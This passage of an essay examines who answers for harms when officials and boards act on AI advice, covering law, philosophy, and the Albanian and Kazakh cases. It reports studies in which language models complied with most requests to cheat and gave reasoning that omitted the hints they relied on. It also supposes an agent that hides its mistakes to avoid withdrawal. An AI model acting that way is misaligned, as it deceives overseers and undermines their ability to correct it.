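Suppose that keeping all 60 day centres would have prevented 3,400 admissions, 600 fewer than the recommended plan. If the minister had kept them, her critics could have said that she put 600 people in hospital by ignoring the evidence. She could have replied only that she was worried about relatives, a worry she could not quantify. Following the recommendation also carries a risk, but she has no figure for it and nobody asks her to defend it in advance. A minister who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore follow the recommendation, even if she suspects that the system is missing something.

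Benoît Heilbrunn's *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes similar behaviour in companies. A manager rates an employee as underperforming because a dashboard recommends it. When someone challenges her, she cites the dashboard's indicators instead of offering her own judgement. Heilbrunn argues that organisations are getting better at recording how they reach decisions while fewer people in them can answer for the results. His examples are imagined, so the paper cannot show how often this happens.

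The defence is weaker than it sounds, because advice can be the best available by a measure that nobody should have used. Under Thompson's tests for officials' excuses, ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee exactly if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Our minister could not have known which relatives would give up work, but anyone who closes 35 day centres for people with dementia should expect some of the burden to fall on families.

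Officials also often say that they had no choice. Thompson takes this to mean that they did not choose the options they were given, and asks which alternatives were realistically open to them. If the minister could have asked for the second-best plan, or for an estimate of the effect on families, she had a choice. She would not be excused just because any other minister would have followed the system too. That excuse would cover every other minister as well, so no one would be responsible for a mistake that is common enough.

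The defence sometimes succeeds. If the minister had asked what the objective left out and received a careful answer, and the harm then came from something nobody had reason to expect, she would not deserve blame. Such cases are not unique to AI. Matthias himself describes a technician who drives a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

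### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most writers on the subject want to close. In a tragic choice, two obligations conflict and a person can meet only one. Making such choices is a burden, and delegating them to a machine could lighten it. Danaher thinks people can get this benefit only if they accept some gaps.

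Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, make a broader argument that does not depend on dilemmas or anyone's feelings. They imagine a government choosing whether human officials or an AI system should decide applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so the same number of people would go without money they are owed. But if officials decide, some of them will also become responsible for wronging an applicant. That is bad for the officials because it can bring punishment and guilt. Munch and colleagues think this responsibility makes a person's life go worse even if nobody ever finds out.

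They support this last claim with the example of a parent whose daughter was in a fight in which one person wrongfully attacked the other. The parent hopes the daughter was not the attacker. That hope would still make sense if both fighters had died and nobody but the parent would ever see the evidence.

A critic might object that automation also deprives officials of credit for good decisions. Munch and colleagues reply by comparing two sets of decisions on job applications. In one, a recruiter decides two cases correctly. In the other, she decides three correctly and rejects a qualified candidate out of racial prejudice. If a right decision were worth 10 points and a wrong one minus 10, both sets would total 20. Yet it seems better to have made the first set, which suggests that wrongdoing counts for more than credit for a right decision. They conclude only that governments have some reason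 to welcome gaps, and that other reasons may outweigh it in most real cases. They leave open whether gaps exist.

The argument applies less well to a cabinet than to a benefits office. It treats the number of mistakes as fixed, but people who expect no blame may take less care in choosing and checking the machine, so mistakes could increase. A minister also took a job that involves making hard choices for other people. If nobody is responsible for those choices, she is spared some guilt, but the people she harms can no longer hold her to account.

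The tragic choice also remains when a machine divides the money. If fall prevention and day centres compete for the same budget, whoever wrote an objective that counts only hospital admissions has already weighed admissions against family life. The minister may feel less burdened because she does not realise that she, or someone in her ministry, has made that choice.

### Choosing the objective

The case for a gap is weakest here. People choose an objective deliberately and can often foresee what kind of harm it will do. Matthias nearly concedes this in his footnotes. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced specialist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. Yet he adds in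 a footnote that the programmer had decided, correctly, to shift the errors towards the less dangerous kind.

Nobody could have predicted which healthy patient would get a frightening diagnosis, but the programmer knew that some would. If he had instead accepted more missed cancers to reduce false alarms, it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for the missed cancers. Another footnote allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist emphasize earlier decisions like these.

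Optimisation can make this kind of foresight easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how a machine reduces what its objective omits to gain more of what it includes. An official who cannot predict which plan a system will recommend may therefore still have a good idea that it will harm the people whose losses its objective omits. In the case of the hundred training places, simple arithmetic was enough to show that a weight of 1 would leave the region with none.

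Sparrow's argument is also much weaker outside war. He thinks it is unfair to blame a commander when a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that shells will land off target. A system that divides a budget according to an objective the ministry gave it looks much more like artillery.

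In some cases it remains difficult to assign blame. A default weight may be left over from an earlier version of the system, so nobody now in office chose it. A platform like the one in Santoro's city may pursue intermediate objectives that no official has read. Or the person who picked the measure may have made a modest error that, applied to a whole country, did far more damage than he deserves blame for. For such cases, Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to monitor how an organisation works and to correct its faults or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, a forum can blame them for the neglect, even if many people contributed to the disaster itself.

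## The position that people and institutions are already accountable

Many lawyers and philosophers think that people who look for a responsibility gap overlook the obvious candidates. In the day-centre case, somebody chose the objective, the contractor and the time allowed for review, and the minister signed the plan. Each of these people could have acted differently, and each works for an institution that can ask why they didn't. If nobody can say who made one of these choices, the ministry failed to keep a record of it and could start keeping such records. On this view, people create accountability gaps, often unintentionally, and can remove them.

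### Answering without being to blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if a harm traces back to people, they are responsible, so there is no gap. If it traces back to nobody, and it makes no sense to blame a machine, there is still no gap because nobody deserved blame. A landslide that kills a walker leaves no responsibility gap for the same reason.

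This won't satisfy the relatives who gave up work when the day centres closed. They might accept that nobody deserves blame and still want to know why it happened. Tigard offers them more when he describes responsibility as a flexible process that people can adapt to new technology. A 2024 reply, *Find the Gap*, agrees that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in what they knew and controlled, but objects that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies this. It argues, drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that holding people responsible makes them better at acting responsibly. A minister who has to face the relatives, even over a harm she did not foresee, is more likely to ask about the effects on families next time.

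Maximilian Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer because he caused the death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against such accidents. The answer can simply be that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It does not require fault, and a driver who took due care can still escape blame.

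If the lorry drives itself, engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users may all have helped to cause the accident, and many of them were obliged to guard against it. The budget involves a similar range of people. Kiener's argument makes it hard for the minister to tell the relatives that the system's advice was nothing to do with her. But it doesn't identify which of five people can reopen a centre, and Kiener accepts that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice. Strict answerability alone also doesn't supply the consequences that Bovens requires.

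### Four barriers that people put up

Victims often fail to get an answer even though many people owe them one. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 study of computerised society named four barriers to accountability. She and her co-authors updated the study for systems that learn from data in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022). They attribute the barriers to how people produce software and fit it into institutions, not to the nature of software.

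Thompson described the barrier of *many hands* in government. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often start from a large model that another company has trained. If that company never stated what its model was suitable for, it may share the blame for a harm that appears years later in someone else's product. Cooper and colleagues consider such harms technically hard, but not impossible, to trace. They recommend auditing each stage of the work separately instead of waiting to examine the finished system.

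People who blame *bugs* treat errors as a natural hazard of computing. This excuse is more plausible for learning systems, which always make some mistakes. Suppose a system that looks for skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time. It will misjudge about 600 of every 10,000 people it examines, and its makers can say they expected this. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough and that patients should bear the errors.

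Nissenbaum's third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*, in which people blame the machine as though it had meant to do harm. Cooper and colleagues add that mathematical guarantees can serve the same purpose. The makers of the cancer system can point out that it performed exactly as promised, as if the error rate were a fact of nature. Similarly, "the plan scored highest" accurately describes the system's output but draws attention away from the official who decided what would count towards the score.

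*Ownership without liability* describes companies that claim strong rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. Some suppliers cite trade secrets to stop independent auditors from examining their systems. Similarly, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

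The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group backed by the Ministry of Justice, is more confident about existing law. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, it thinks English courts can deal with harm from AI by extending established principles case by case. It also expects companies to divide liability among themselves mainly through contracts. The committee and the taskforce could both be right, since the courts may have every doctrine they need even if a ministry has already signed a contract that makes it pay for the supplier's mistakes.

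Cooper and colleagues are also encouraged that many computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discrimination by their systems, and to see it as poor work rather than an unavoidable result of biased historical data. Where fault remains too hard to establish, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof that they did anything wrong. Strict liability suits faulty medical devices better than budgets. A legislature could make the ministry compensate carers, but it would first have to decide which of the many people who lose from a lawful policy deserve payment.

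### Ethics sinks

Some organisations make matters worse by treating the machine as a colleague. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term *ethics sink* for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent. If the ministry tells a family that "the adviser decided to merge the centres", the family may think they know who was responsible and stop looking.

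Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people choose to design both the technology and the institution around it. Their model is the bureaucracy described by the sociologist Max Weber, in which officials follow orders and rules, keep records and answer to superiors in a chain that ends with elected politicians. An official who obeys the rules carries little personal blame, but only because the responsibility passes to somebody else in the chain. AI can fit into this structure as procedures and filing systems do. A civil servant can cite a procedure to justify a decision without anyone blaming the procedure itself.

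They set three requirements. Every decision that AI affects must have a clear and fair line of human accountability. Users must be able to check that a system's outputs are right. And governments should introduce AI only where it does not weaken either of bureaucracy's two purposes, which are to carry out the legislature's wishes faithfully and to keep the state stable over the long term. Stability depends partly on officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question a bad instruction or report it. If one system takes over the judgements of hundreds of officials, that variety may disappear even if the system is accurate.

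Schmitz and Bryson do not think officials need to understand how a system works internally. If a system marks where two documents disagree, for example, a clerk can read both and check whether it marked the right points. They believe such checks are always feasible as long as laws and policy outcomes remain intelligible to people. That seems too optimistic for advice to a cabinet. If a system predicts that merging day centres will prevent 4,000 admissions, officials cannot check the prediction by reading documents, and the admissions figures will arrive only after the centres have closed.

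Their framework also gives AI no part in setting an organisation's goals or deciding between contested policies. A system that only estimates the effects of several plans could meet this condition, but one that ranks the plans comes close to breaching it, unless elected politicians have decided how it should weigh the effects.

Gualdi and Cordella (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making*, doubt that human and machine contributions separate so neatly. They studied AI in Britain's visa service and COMPAS, which scores defendants for American courts. They conclude that AI becomes entangled with an organisation's legal and administrative rules, so that people and the machine share responsibility for the decision. Although that may describe how the decision came about, Schmitz and Bryson have a good practical reason to end every line of accountability with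 a person, because a visa service can retrain or dismiss only its staff.

### What a minister has to ask

English public law already takes roughly this position. An authority remains legally responsible for a decision it took on advice, whether the advice came from a civil servant, a consultant or a machine. The law adds special safeguards for fully automated decisions, but they do not cover decisions in which a human had a meaningful part. One of the main tests for these decisions comes from a 1970s dispute about schools.

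The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. After a local election, a new council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils in a hurry, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without them.

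Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this *Tameside* duty extends to AI. If a system materially influences a decision, officials should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far they must inquire should depend on the statute they are acting under and how heavily they rely on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key data came from or how good it was.

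The day-centre plan shows why a system's suitability has to be assessed separately from its reliability. The system predicted hospital admissions correctly, so a minister who asked only about its accuracy would have been reassured. To learn about the relatives, she would have had to ask whether a system with no data on families was suitable for deciding where to put services that families depend on.

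The relatives would still find it hard to win under English law. Huq explains that courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that a decision is not unlawful merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The missing facts must be so central that deciding without them was irrational. A court later added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important the relevant information becomes, which would help the relatives somewhat.

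The administrative law scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where a system threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system becomes more central as officials rely more on that system. He is proposing how judges should apply the duty, and the cases he builds on concern ordinary human decisions. Even a successful claim would usually only cancel the decision, and the minister could then ask about families, consider the answer and close the same 35 centres.

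### What a board has to watch

In company law, courts also examine how decision-makers informed themselves, and are even more reluctant to judge what they decided. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the *business judgement rule*, a presumption that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders normally have to overcome that presumption before a court will second-guess a decision.

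In a hypothetical case, a Delaware gas supplier asks an AI system how to cut the cost of customer service, and the system recommends closing the telephone line. The board agrees. The company saves $8 million a year, but thousands of elderly customers can no longer report that their heating has failed. The business judgment rule will almost certainly protect the directors if closing the line was legal and they considered the matter properly.

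They could lose that protection by approving the plan without looking at it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with little information about its value. The state's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for such carelessness, and many have. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to people, so a board that relied on an AI system's report would be better protected if a qualified person had checked and signed it.

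Directors also have a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 case *Caremark*. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and then monitor it. They are liable only if they utterly failed to set one up or knowingly ignored the problems it revealed, and such claims rarely succeed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, survived an early attempt to dismiss it. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk.

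If the gas supplier's AI system were illegally cutting off customers and the board had no means of finding out, shareholders might have a *Caremark* claim. The closed telephone line is different because it broke no law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, a Delaware court refused to treat a failure to foresee business risks as a failure of oversight. Shareholders bring *Caremark* claims on the company's behalf, so any damages compensate the company for its own losses. Customers left without heating would have to rely on regulators, consumer law or bad publicity.

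### Whether delegation changes behaviour

Experiments suggest that many people behave differently when they delegate, which makes the view that they remain responsible harder to apply. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so lying was profitable. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants gave the instructions.

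| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, which let participants choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to tell the program to report a false number, such as a six after rolling a one. With the dial, they could ask for profit and let the program misreport rolls without an explicit instruction. The scale exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Even so, an official who sets an objective does much the same thing as a participant using the dial, choosing a goal without spelling out how to reach it.

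The instructions seem to matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. When participants wrote to human and machine agents in ordinary language, there was no clear difference in how much cheating they requested over die rolls. In a second task, participants could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare slightly less of the participants' income than human agents, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent.

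Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Explicitly forbidding the particular lie worked better than general reminders about honesty. An analyst in a ministry may likewise refuse to write an objective that ignores families, and a minister who replaces her with software may lose that objection without noticing.

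The evidence on whether people behave worse when machines are involved is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes earlier work in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. But in its own experiment, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, delegating to machines encouraged cooperation. The participants in these experiments could keep their distance from the result, and none had to explain themselves to a parliament or a court. An official who expects questions about her objective may be more careful.

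Voters are a forum too, so their reactions matter. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the aircraft itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If voters judge policy the same way, a minister can protect herself by emphasizing how much the system decided. But voters may be less forgiving of a politician who had months to consider a budget than of a commander whose weapon chose its own target, and a study of war crimes cannot show whether they are.

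### The nearest employee

People can also be held accountable for an automated system's failure when they had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which a company distracts from its own unclear instructions or misleading design by accusing the user of misusing the product. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

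Suppose the ministry in the day-centre case gives a regional manager two days to confirm the 35 closures. Her screen shows the predicted hospital admissions for each centre and nothing about relatives, and her superiors have told her to reject a closure only if she finds an error in the data. She finds none and confirms them all. When the relatives protest, the ministry announces that a human checked every closure and disciplines her for failing to raise the problem of longer journeys.

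The line of accountability is complete on paper, because a named manager reviewed the decision, had the power to stop it and suffered a consequence. But she did not choose the objective, could not change it and had no information about the harm. This would not count as legitimate under Schmitz and Bryson's framework, because the manager had something to lose but lacked the real discretion that the framework also requires.

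Defenders of existing accountability can reply, as in the case of Santoro's city, that a forum should question the people who made the earlier choices. The manager's case still weakens the claim that people are *already* accountable, because it is much easier to show that a forum could call the budget official and the minister to answer than that one will. The manager's signature is on the closures, while the official's choice of what to count may be recorded only in an old email or a contract. The people who decide whom to discipline may also have approved the objective, in which case they have little reason to look beyond the manager.

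## The position that the AI system itself could be held accountable

A few philosophers and computer scientists argue that the AI system itself could also be held accountable for a harmful decision. Most of them point out that courts hold companies accountable even though companies aren't conscious. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

### Agents that are not human

The philosopher Christian List makes this comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He counts something as an agent if it has goals, represents its surroundings in some way, and acts on that representation to pursue the goals. Some organisations fit this description, and their decisions do not always match what their members think. Suppose a charity's rule is to open a clinic only if the need is urgent and it can afford the running costs.

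| | Is the need urgent? | Can the charity afford it? | Should it open the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the trustees vote on the first two questions and apply the rule, the charity opens the clinic, although two of the three think it should not. It would be odd to attribute that decision to either of those two. List and Philip Pettit have long argued that in such cases people should hold the organisation responsible as well as its members.

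An agent can have goals, as a cat does, without being morally responsible for its actions. On List and Pettit's account, a responsible agent faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in moral terms with access to the relevant evidence, and controls which option it takes. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet these conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else took on the liability.

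The system that recommended merging the day centres fails two of these tests. Its records contained nothing about patients' relatives, so it could not judge how the closures would affect them, and the minister controlled the decision. A current language model can at least discuss what a family loses when a day centre closes, though philosophers disagree about whether that is moral judgement. Control is the harder condition for any adviser to meet. Giving an AI adviser more power over the outcome would be a strange way to improve accountability, but it is the only way a government could make the adviser more responsible by List's standard.

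### Personhood as a set of tools

A *legal person* is anything that can hold legal rights and duties of its own. A company is one, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. As "electronic persons", they would have had to make good any damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed the status.

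*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons. It argues that lawmakers could give an AI agent only the duties that solve a particular problem, without first settling whether it is conscious. For example, an agent that makes contracts could have its own identity, so that a wronged customer would know what to bring a claim against and a court could sanction it.

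Maritime law already works somewhat like this. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is an elusive company abroad, a court can often arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the repairs, without anyone having to think that the ship did wrong. This works because a ship is valuable and cannot leave the harbour once the court has seized it. But a seized copy of software may be worth nothing, and its owner may have another copy running elsewhere, so a court would need a deposit or an insurance policy to draw on.

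The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have enacted laws that deny personhood to AI systems, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. Legislatures in these states could still require the owner of an AI agent to pay a deposit.

### Explanations, money and sanctions

Explaining is the requirement in Bovens's definition that an AI system could most easily help meet. The system could answer each of the 2,000 relatives who gave up work, at any hour, which no minister could do.

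The relatives would still need to know whether the AI system's explanation was true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed the answers of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. Ministers also invent reasons after the fact, but parliament can question a minister's officials to check her account, and she may lose her job if she lied. Records of an AI system's data, objective and rejected options are probably better evidence than its explanation.

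An AI system can compensate people only if it has assets. Suppose a legislature decides that the 2,000 relatives deserve compensation, and each has lost £15,000 in a year, or £30 million in total. If the system is a legal person with a fund of £5 million, each relative gets £2,500. The legislature could make the ministry pay the remaining £25 million, but then the relatives would do just as well with a claim against the ministry alone.

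Sanctions are harder still to apply. A minister who has to resign loses a position she wanted to keep, and she knew beforehand that this could happen, as does her successor. If the ministry withdraws its AI system, the loss falls on the ministry, and there is little reason to think the system loses anything it cares about. Retraining the system is more like correcting the misleading instruction on a housing form than disciplining the official who followed it. The relatives may well care more about that correction than about anyone's punishment. But retraining is a repair by the system's owner, and a person has to decide to do it.

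Penalties can change what an AI system does. Engineers train many systems by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and they could penalise this one for every relative who leaves work. Such a "sanction" would just change the system's objective. A more capable agent might foresee being withdrawn and try to avoid it, which would be closer to deterrence, but the threat of withdrawal would also give the agent a reason to hide its mistakes.

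The comparison between AI systems and companies is weakest on deterrence. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money and may cost its managers their bonuses, so people inside the company have reason to change how it works. An AI system has no shareholders or managers. Its owners and developers are in the equivalent position, and a court could fine them directly.

### A shield for the people behind it

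The best-known reply to the European Parliament's idea is *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accept that legislators could make an AI system a legal person, since legal personhood is a fiction that the law can extend to almost anything. But they object that people would use the artificial person to escape their own liabilities, while its victims would struggle to get any redress from it.

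One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the member states, which could easily have paid, but the English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

A ministry could do something similar by assigning its budget decisions to an AI system and telling anyone with a complaint to sue the system. This would turn the ethics sink that Schmitz and Bryson warn about into law.

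Supporters of limited personhood answer that courts sometimes look behind a company to owners who have abused it, and that a statute could make an AI system's duties add to human duties and never replace them. Such a statute would remove most of the danger but also most of the benefit. If the ministry and its supplier remain fully liable, the relatives gain from a claim against the system only when neither can pay or nobody can trace them. This could happen with an agent that someone has released on the internet and abandoned, but it is much less likely with an AI adviser that belongs to a government.

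### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, which had started as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Rama said that decisions on tenders for public contracts had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers", according to MercoPress (2025). But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

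The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Two presidential decrees partly answered the question by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

Diella appeared before parliament on 18 September in a pre-recorded video, so members could not question it. Rama could have answered questions, but opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025).

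A year later, Diella had probably not decided any tenders. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera 'ministra' en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government announcement, the economy minister describes AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn. Diella still makes public appearances, including a video message presenting a new model of centralised procurement, which 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) covered in November.

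Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. The court dismissed the request in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. They added that responsibility for anything an institution does through AI always stays with the body or official with the legal power to do it. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), they noted that Diella has no assets or legal responsibility of its own.

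The court concluded that it could not review the decrees, because they concerned one named office-holder and set no general rule, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. It therefore did not find the decrees constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

The opposition's question has an answer in principle. If an official commits a crime in awarding a contract, the police can arrest that official, whatever Diella recommended. In practice, the right person may be hard to find because, as Vanguardia points out, the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Rama answers for running the system, but someone else may have the power to award contracts.

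Meanwhile, in an unrelated case, prosecutors put the director of AKSHI and her deputy under house arrest over allegations that officials rigged tenders to benefit a criminal group. AKSHI is the state agency that built and runs Diella. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that no one had been convicted. There is also no sign that anyone used Diella to commit the alleged offences.

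The actress Anila Bisha has brought a civil case over Diella's appearance against the government, which, unlike Diella, has money and can appear in court. She told DW that she had signed a contract allowing the use of her image and voice for a chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister.

### A vote on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund

Kazakhstan's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave an AI system a vote on its board. The fund manages about $88 billion of assets, including oil companies, uranium mines and the national railway, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. In October 2025 it made SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) a "digital independent member" of the board to reduce the influence of human factors and make its governance more transparent.

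In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, describes SKAI's first six meetings. Each had three to seven items, so SKAI cast between 18 and 42 votes in total. It prepared a conclusion on each item and voted accordingly. Like the other directors, it voted in favour of practically everything.

SKAI's voting record is hard to interpret. Boards often approve most of what managers bring them, so SKAI may have assessed every proposal carefully and found it sound. But a system that could not recognise a bad proposal would have voted the same way. The fund could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing SKAI's conclusions, or by testing the system on old proposals that turned out badly.

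Another problem would be easier to see in a close vote than in a near-unanimous one. Suppose eight human directors split evenly over closing a railway line, and SKAI casts the deciding vote to close it. The four opponents can say they voted against it, and the four supporters can say they had no majority without SKAI. The supporters still owe an explanation, but nobody can sue SKAI for breach of a director's duties or deter it with the threat of losing its seat.

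Kazakhstan's financial regulator thinks an AI system cannot hold such a seat. A minority shareholders' association asked it about the appointment and published the reply in January 2026. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026), the regulator replied that the law on joint-stock companies allows only human beings ("natural persons") to be directors of any such company, including those the state owns. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear both personal responsibility and a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests.

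It is unclear whether SKAI has kept its vote. The regulator's reply, as published, stated the law but did not order the fund to remove it. At the time, the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, told the government that 70 per cent of management decisions would involve AI within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*.

The fund's leadership has since changed for reasons with no known connection to SKAI. Anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov in November 2026 on suspicion of an offence they have not described, and no court has found him guilty. The prime minister, who chairs the board, promised stronger board oversight and better internal audits. Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund had a new head by 1 December. To follow the regulator's reading of the law, the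 board would have to take away SKAI's vote, though it could keep the system as an adviser.

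## The position that explicit objectives make decisions easier to judge

Outsiders cannot tell how either SKAI or the human directors weighed the proposals SKAI voted for. Some economists and lawyers think the human side of this problem is harder, because officials have always traded some people's interests against others' and rarely say how much weight they give each. Somebody must give an optimising system an objective before it can run, and a forum can then read that objective, test it and demand a change.

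Suppose the minister in the day-centre case had closed the 35 centres after a meeting with her officials, without any AI system. Parliament would have to rely on her memory and perhaps some minutes, and her officials might disagree about whether anyone had mentioned the relatives. Because she did use a system, parliament can ask for its objective and find that it counted only hospital admissions. This makes the omission of the relatives much easier to prove, although the harm is the same.

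### What investigators can ask of an algorithm

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make this argument about American discrimination law in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). Suppose a company hires few women as sales staff. It may be discriminating, or it may have had few strong applications from women. The hiring manager may lie about her reasons, or she may not know them, since people often choose first and work out their reasons afterwards.

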